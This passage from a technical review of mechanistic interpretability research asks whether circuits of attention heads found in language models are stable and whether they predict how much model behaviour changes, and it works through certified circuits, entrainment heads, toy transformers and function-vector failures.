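If different prompts use different circuits, researchers can find a circuit for each prompt. This avoids averaging over prompts that work differently, and each circuit explains a particular answer. Franco and colleagues, whose work Bayat Makou and colleagues discuss, traced circuits this way for the names task in three small models. The circuits clustered into families that followed the prompt templates. Some heads kept their general role across families but carried different internal signals.

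Finding a separate circuit for each prompt loses generality, because the search has to run the model on a prompt before it can return a circuit. The circuit therefore explains an answer that is already known. It can be used to predict the next answer only if the same circuit recurs, and most components in Oskin's prediction-specific sets appeared only once.

It is also hard to tell how good a circuit for a single prompt is. On one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 connections whose faithfulness differed from the ideal value of 1 by 0.27, but adding more connections raised the error to about 80. Errors this large mostly arise because faithfulness divides by the full model's effect, which is close to zero on some prompts. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem, but a circuit for a single prompt can't be averaged this way.

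As a middle course, Rai and colleagues score every connection on every prompt, cluster the prompts with similar scores, and search for one circuit per cluster. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the clustering largely separated the two variants without using their labels. For the other pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts. Any prediction would require assigning a new prompt to a cluster, which remains an open problem.

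### Guaranteed stability

The opposite response is to keep one circuit for the whole task but include only the parts that don't depend on the exact choice of prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this by running an ordinary search many times:

1. Delete each prompt in the dataset at random with probability $p$, and run the search on the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and estimate how often the search includes each component or connection.
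3. Include it if the search almost always does, with a frequency above a threshold $\tau$. Exclude it if the search almost never does. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, every firm decision to include or exclude then stays the same under any $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

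With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Covering more changes requires deleting a larger share of the prompts. Anani and colleagues report values of $r$ up to 59. Whatever the threshold, reaching 59 requires each run to delete nearly 99% of the prompts, so the method needs a large dataset.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had the same perfect accuracy as those found by the ordinary search, with fewer connections. They kept 12.9% of the model's connections instead of 30% on the names task, and 1% instead of 4% on the task about later years. On a shifted version of a harder names task, the certified circuit was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit. Unstable connections therefore seem mostly unnecessary on these tasks, and sometimes harmful.

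The method omits any component on which the runs disagree. Suppose two heads are interchangeable and the search picks each in half the runs. Neither reaches the threshold, so the certified circuit omits both, even though the task needs one of them. The large pool of substitutable heads that Nam and colleagues found suggests this could happen often on some tasks, although it evidently did little damage to accuracy in GPT-2 small.

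The guarantee is also narrower than the word "certified" may suggest. It applies only to which components the procedure selects, so a search that consistently favors one of several sufficient circuits would pass. It doesn't cover rewriting every prompt in a new template, because that changes the whole dataset, far more than $r$ edits. Anani and colleagues also judged their language circuits by accuracy, not by how well the circuits match the strength of the model's preference.

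## Whether a small circuit predicts how much behavior changes

Researchers could use ten heads to predict only that the model will favor "small" over "big", or also to predict the size of that preference, for example 1.4 nats normally and 0.9 nats once three specific heads are removed. Evidence that the heads predict the direction is easy to mistake for evidence that they predict the size, because both usually come from the same experiment, in which researchers remove a few heads and see the answer change.

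### Four grades of prediction

Predictions about behavior come in four grades, from easiest to hardest:

1. Direction: the sign of an effect. Removing these heads will weaken the preference for "small".
2. Ranking: which of two effects is larger. Removing them will weaken the preference more on one prompt than on another.
3. Size on new prompts: the effect in nats, on prompts of the same kind as those used to find the circuit.
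4. Size under new conditions: the effect in nats for an intervention or context that played no part in finding the circuit, such as a new combination of removed heads or a prompt with three times as many examples.

Most of the evidence so far concerns which direction behavior changes and which heads matter more. Wang's writers and cancellers moved the answer in the expected direction on new prompts, and Yin and Steinhardt's FV heads, chosen on one set of tasks, mattered more than induction heads on another set. The weighted sums in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reproduce mainly the size of the function vector, not the strength of a preference.

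For the two harder grades, the natural measure is out-of-sample $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y_{\text{train}})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the measured effect on new prompt $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the forecast, and $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ is the average effect on the prompts used to build the forecast. A perfect forecast scores 1, always guessing $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ scores 0, and a forecast worse than that scores below 0.

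This measure is much stricter than a correlation. Suppose the true effects on three prompts are 1, 2 and 3 nats, the old average was 2, and the circuit predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, but the squared errors add up to 14, compared with 2 for predicting the old average each time, so $R^2_{\text{out}}$ is −6.

The average effect is the weakest baseline. A circuit should also predict behavior better than an equal number of random heads, preferably from the same layers, since otherwise the search for special heads has added nothing. And it should predict better than a curve fitted to behavior alone. If the preference for "small" rises smoothly with the number of examples, that curve can forecast it without any information about the model's internals. For antonyms, a fair test would choose ten heads on one set of prompts and fit a line from their summed output to the model's margin.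 It would then compare that line's predictions on new prompts with those of a line fitted the same way for random heads and those of the behavioral curve.

### The argument from many small contributions

The skeptical case against small circuits can be put in four steps:

1. Many heads contribute to the behavior.
2. Each of them contributes only a little.
3. A small circuit therefore omits most of the effect.
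4. So a small circuit can't predict the effect.

The premises hold in at least one well-studied case, Gao and Gao's main model. About ninety of its upper-layer heads look up the labels of matching examples, and none of its heads directly writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer. A circuit limited to any ten of those ninety heads would leave out most of the lookup.

But the last step follows only if the omitted heads vary from prompt to prompt independently of the heads in the circuit. If they vary together, the circuit can still predict the behavior, just as a poll of a thousand voters can predict an election because the people it leaves out tend to vote like the people it includes.

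An invented example shows how much depends on this. Let 200 heads each contribute

$$c_h = 0.01\,s + \varepsilon_h$$

nats to the preference for the right answer. The task strength $s$ is the same for every head on a given prompt, and it varies between prompts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise $\varepsilon_h$ is independent for each head, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so for a single head it is twice as large as the shared signal. On average the 200 heads supply 2 nats, and any ten of them supply 0.1, or 5%.

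Across prompts, the variance of the total is $2^2 + 200 \times 0.02^2 = 4.08$. The variance of the ten-head sum is $0.1^2 + 10 \times 0.02^2 = 0.014$, and the covariance of the two is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.004 = 0.204$. The share of the total's variance that the ten heads predict is therefore

$$\frac{0.204^2}{0.014 \times 4.08} \approx 0.73$$

If $s$ is instead fixed at 1 on every prompt, the heads still supply 2 nats on average, and ten of them still supply 5% of that. But only the independent noise now varies, so the ten heads predict 5% of the variance.

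| Heads in the circuit | Share of the effect | Variance predicted, shared factor | Variance predicted, no shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 73% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 85% | 10% |
| 50 | 25% | 94% | 25% |

The shared signal grows in proportion to the number of heads, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number, so a modest sample of heads is enough to average out most of the noise.

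A circuit with low faithfulness can still predict behavior well. Run alone, the ten heads would produce 0.1 nats where the model produces 2, a faithfulness of 0.05. Using that output directly as the forecast would give an $R^2_{\text{out}}$ of about −0.8. To reach 73%, the forecaster has to multiply the ten-head sum by about 15 and add a constant, both learned from earlier prompts.

The example also has two limitations. Any ten heads would predict equally well, so a successful forecast would not show that the search had found special heads. And the ten heads can predict the size of the preference on new prompts only while the other 190 keep following $s$. If someone removes a hundred of those, the average preference drops to 1 nat, but the forecast stays at 2 because the ten-head reading has not changed. Opposing heads could cause the same error without any intervention if their opposition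 varies with something other than $s$, such as which label came last in the prompt.

### Whether real heads share a factor

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) gives partial evidence that heads vary together. The researchers used ordinary linear regression to predict each head's query, key and value vectors from those of a few other heads, in several models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, five well-chosen heads predicted another head's keys on web text with an average $R^2$ of 0.76, and three heads reached 0.71. With a single head as the predictor, the average $R^2$ was below 0.05 before training and the median was 0.57 afterward, so the models learn this structure.

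But none of these vectors is a head's effect on an answer. The values come closest to what a head writes, and they showed the least sharing. As one model trained, its heads' key projections overlapped more and more within each layer, while the value projections stayed nearly orthogonal. Replacing real values with reconstructed ones also did more damage than replacing keys did. Because the data are tokens of ordinary text, much of the variation in these regressions may reflect which word each token is. Prediction on few-shot prompts requires heads to vary together across prompts for the same task, which is a different and probably harder condition.

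Gao and Gao found a more specific shared factor. Early heads in their models detect whether any label has appeared twice, and other heads gather this information into one direction at the query position. That direction turns all the label-reading heads up or down together. When no label has repeated, the label-reading heads attend to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. This signal can't be the shared factor behind antonyms, though, because the answers in an antonym prompt normally don't repeat.

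They also made one of the few direct tests of whether size can be predicted. They modeled the attention that each reading head pays to the matching labels with a softmax formula. Its inputs are the number of matching labels, the total number of labels, and how strongly the head favors the first token. They fitted each head's constants on prompts with twelve examples, and the formula then predicted attention on prompts with one label per class, in two models. The same constants failed on longer prompts. In a softmax, the total attention to the matching labels grows with their number, but each head gave them a roughly fixed total, which was divided among more labels as prompts grew.

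The predicted size of the attention was right in one new context and wrong in another. Converting attention into a preference in nats would also require knowing what the heads copy and how the later layers respond.

### Switching off unwanted copying

Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not. Research on it provides some of the best evidence that a small set of heads has a predictable effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) attached an on-off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. It trained the switches by gradient descent to suppress entrainment while turning off as few heads as possible, then tested them on prompts that had not been used to train them.

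*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the method to whole sentences. Putting "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in makes a model more likely to answer with that irrelevant sentence. Liu and Chu measured the increase in nats per token and trained separate switches for 16 relations, such as a city and its country, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They counted a head as shared if at least eight of the 16 searches switched it off, and 2–4% of heads met this threshold. The table gives averages over the six models.

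| Heads switched off | Entrainment, nats per token | Change in accuracy without context | Change in accuracy with irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | – | – |
| Random, as many as the shared heads | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |
| Heads found for the relation | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |

Switching off the shared heads reduced entrainment in all six models, while switching off random heads did almost nothing. This is strong evidence for the direction of the effect, but its size varied. Entrainment fell by 31% in the base version of Llama and 58% in the base version of Mistral, so "about half" would be a poor forecast for a particular model. Switching off the relation-specific heads nearly eliminated entrainment, but the random sets matched the number of heads in the shared set only, so they are not a full control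 for that result.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested whether heads found on one relation also work on others. Their prompts put a true but irrelevant fact before the query, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They measured the margin between the two answers, which here is the logit of "Beijing" minus the logit of "Tokyo". For each of 19 relations, they searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads (8%) whose removal most favored the right answer. They then tested these sets on prompts where the irrelevant fact had lowered the margin by at least 0.5.

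Removing the 80 heads found on a relation raised the margin by 4.72 on new prompts for that relation. It raised the margin by 3.16 on relations of the same family, such as two kinds of part–whole relation, and by 2.80 on relations from other families. Removing 80 random heads lowered the margin by 0.31, or by 1.00 if they came from the same layers as the selected heads. The direction of the effect therefore transfers broadly, and the effect is larger, on average, for more similar relations.

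Forecasting the size of a new intervention's effect was harder. Zheng and Shi divided the heads for each relation into those shared by all relations, those specific to the family, and those specific to the relation. They removed these groups in different combinations and fitted the gain in margin as a sum of one constant per group. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.572, and allowing the groups to interact raised this only to 0.578. They conclude that the effects are approximately additive. However, both $R^2$ values were computed on the data used for fitting, and the interactions matter more for forecasting than the small rise in $R^2$ suggests. In the fit with interactions, the separate effects of the three groups add up to 4.11, but removing all three together raises the margin by 5.12. Adding the separate effects would therefore underestimate the joint effect by about a fifth. That is respectable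 for a new combination of heads, although it is an average over prompts.

Extrapolating from fewer heads would have produced a larger error. Removing the 20 top-ranked heads in a search over all relations restored 21% of the margin lost to the irrelevant fact. Scaling that up in proportion predicts 83% for the top 80 heads, but removing them restored 146%. The amount restored also depends on the kind of intervention. On a sample of 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs from a prompt without the irrelevant fact, instead of setting them to zero. This restored 60% of the lost margin. A recovery above 100% means that zeroing the heads does more than undo the distraction, so its effect is a poor measure of how much the heads contributed to the distraction.

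### A model small enough for a theory

In very small models, a theory of the circuit can give numerical predictions. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A model can do well either by estimating those probabilities from the sequence itself, using an induction head, or by recognizing which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and recalling its memorized probabilities.

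The recognition circuit forms a task vector by averaging a code $\lambda$ for every pair of neighboring symbols, and then combines this vector with the current symbol to make its prediction:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i) \qquad\qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector from a sequence of chain A with one from a sequence of chain B, the model predicted according to chain B's probabilities. Those probabilities are known in advance, so this is a forecast of how much an intervention changes behavior, the hardest of the four grades of prediction.

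They also developed a theory of when the induction head appears in training. They reduced the transformer to a model in which two numbers dominate: $\delta$, the first layer's extra attention to the previous symbol, and $\beta$, the strength with which the second layer matches the current symbol to earlier ones. Early in training on sequences of length $N$, these grow at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N} \qquad\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

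where $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are constants that depend on the chains. Because $\beta$ grows faster, it sets the pace, and the time until the induction head forms should be proportional to $N/H_N$. By this formula, sequences of 1,024 symbols should take about 3.3 times as long as sequences of 256. The scaling held in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP.

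The growth of $\delta$ depends on a slight tendency of the chains to return to the symbol before last. The researchers also forecast what would happen if they removed this correlation by redrawing the second-to-last symbol. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, while $\beta$ grew as before.

These are the most exact successes in this area, but we can learn little from them about choosing ten heads out of a thousand. The circuit takes up most of a two-layer model, so it leaves out few other heads. The scaling law also describes how long a circuit takes to form, not how strongly a trained model prefers an answer. Gibson and colleagues found that more sophisticated optimizers and ways of encoding position add effects that their theory doesn't capture.

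### Circuit use as a sign of correct answers

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared a circuit with simpler predictors in full-sized models. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each preceded by one worked example. The median model solved 87% of problems in digits ("44 + 22 ="), but only 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

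For each model, they used a gradient-based approximation of activation patching to find the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for problems written in digits. They then measured how heavily the model relied on those units for each problem written in words. In English, models were more often correct on problems where they relied on the units more, with a median correlation of 0.38 across models (range 0.11 to 0.56). When a model hardly used the units, its answer was almost always wrong, but heavy use did not guarantee a correct answer.

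They compared this measure with others in Llama 3.1 8B. One was the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Computing entropy requires no knowledge of the circuit. The circuit measure accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness in English, 5.3% in Spanish and 6.0% in Italian. Entropy accounted for 11.9% in English, 20.4% in Spanish and 11.1% in Italian. The circuit measure did at least as well as classifiers trained on the model's activations, and it added information that entropy lacked.

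The circuit measure has moderate success at ranking in formats that weren't used to find the circuit, but it falls short of the behavior-only baseline in two of three languages. It also requires running the model on both the problem and a version with the signs reversed, so it can flag an answer as doubtful only after the model has run. The circuit's units are in MLPs, and the model learned arithmetic in training, so attention heads on few-shot tasks may behave differently.

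### Prediction without causation

In the invented example above, the ten heads cause only 5% of the effect and predict it mainly because they vary with the other heads. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a larger gap between what predicts behavior and what causes it. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could learn either to check the nesting or just to count. Strings such as "))((" show which rule a model learned, because they have equal counts but are not properly nested.

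The researchers looked for attention heads that tracked, at each point in a string, whether closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head on ordinary strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings that revealed which rule they used. Attention on familiar data therefore predicted the direction of a model's behavior on unfamiliar data.

To test whether the heads caused this behavior, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. As expected, models with one type of tracking head then followed the nesting rule less. Models with the other type followed it more, so those heads had been reducing use of the rule, even though their presence was a sign that a model followed it. The researchers suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

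The experiment also tested whether the size of an effect carries over to new conditions, and it clearly did not. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24, so the effect of removing a mechanism on familiar strings was almost no help in predicting its effect on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues propose that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on new data. These are tiny models trained for one purpose, and it is not yet known how far the result extends to large language models.

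### When a better score selects a worse circuit

Researchers often have several candidate circuits and keep the most faithful one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this picks the wrong one. They ran four standard search methods 30 times each on four language-model tasks, including Wang and colleagues' names task, and compared circuits of equal size. They used one set of prompts to score faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. On separate prompts, they mainly measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model.

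When the missing parts of the model were filled in with activations from other prompts, the more faithful circuit did worse on the separate prompts in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the search method. The figure rose to 19–46% with average activations and 38–44% with zeros. A separate test on the task about later years used candidate circuits made by swapping some components of a known circuit for components outside it. With zeros as the replacement, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was the worse one in 53% of pairs, about what chance would give.

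Geng and colleagues attribute this to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive input from components outside it, so replacing the outside activations also changes what the circuit computes. They took 100 pairs that the score had ordered wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This corrected the order in 96 pairs, including on prompts they had not used to choose the signals. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

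Choosing the wrong circuit usually made little difference. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the circuit wrongly ranked higher by faithfulness agreed with the model one or two percentage points less often than its rival. The two measures can also disagree without the faithfulness score being wrong, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall and still give a different top answer on a few close calls. The closer probabilities may matter more for predicting how strongly a model prefers "small". Faithfulness ranks circuits better than chance under one kind of replacement, but the ranking doesn't reliably hold under another.

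### A vector that passed the checks and did another task

Function vectors can fail in a way that doesn't show up in an average score. In an August 2026 experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, researchers extracted vectors for twelve tasks, each moving a month forward by a different number of places $k$, from 0 to 11. With $k = 3$, for example, "March" should give "June". They extracted some vectors from examples that used all twelve months, and others from examples that used only a few.

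The vectors passed three common checks. The model could do each task when it had the examples. Vectors extracted from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Inserting the vectors into prompts without examples raised accuracy, even for the worst set, where it rose from 8% to 26%.

But the vectors from restricted examples mostly made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever $k$ was. The researchers measured this as the share of correct answers minus the share of answers that named a neighboring month, leaving out $k = 0$, 1 and 11, where the two are hard to tell apart.

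| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest $k$ | Correct minus neighboring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The gain in accuracy came largely from the excluded values of $k$. Three of the twelve tasks make up 25%, so a vector can reach 26% accuracy while failing at nearly all the others. The first two checks did not help either, since the restricted sets had higher few-shot accuracy on the hardest task than the full set, and their vectors were slightly more stable.

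Inserting the vectors raised accuracy, so they got the direction right on average, but they failed at ranking. A vector that encoded "move forward by $k$" should help when $k$ is 5 as well as when it is 1. The researchers tried 672 combinations of layer and strength, and none made a restricted vector give the right month more often than a neighboring month.

The evidence comes from one model and one family of tasks, and covers only vectors built from selected heads, because vectors copied from the residual stream didn't work for most values of $k$ even with all twelve months. The researchers blame the small number of distinct months in each prompt. A prompt that repeats three months may leave the task underdetermined, and naming a neighboring month is common in ordinary text. Comparing the intended answer with the most likely alternative, on queries where the two differ, would have exposed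 the problem without running the model again.
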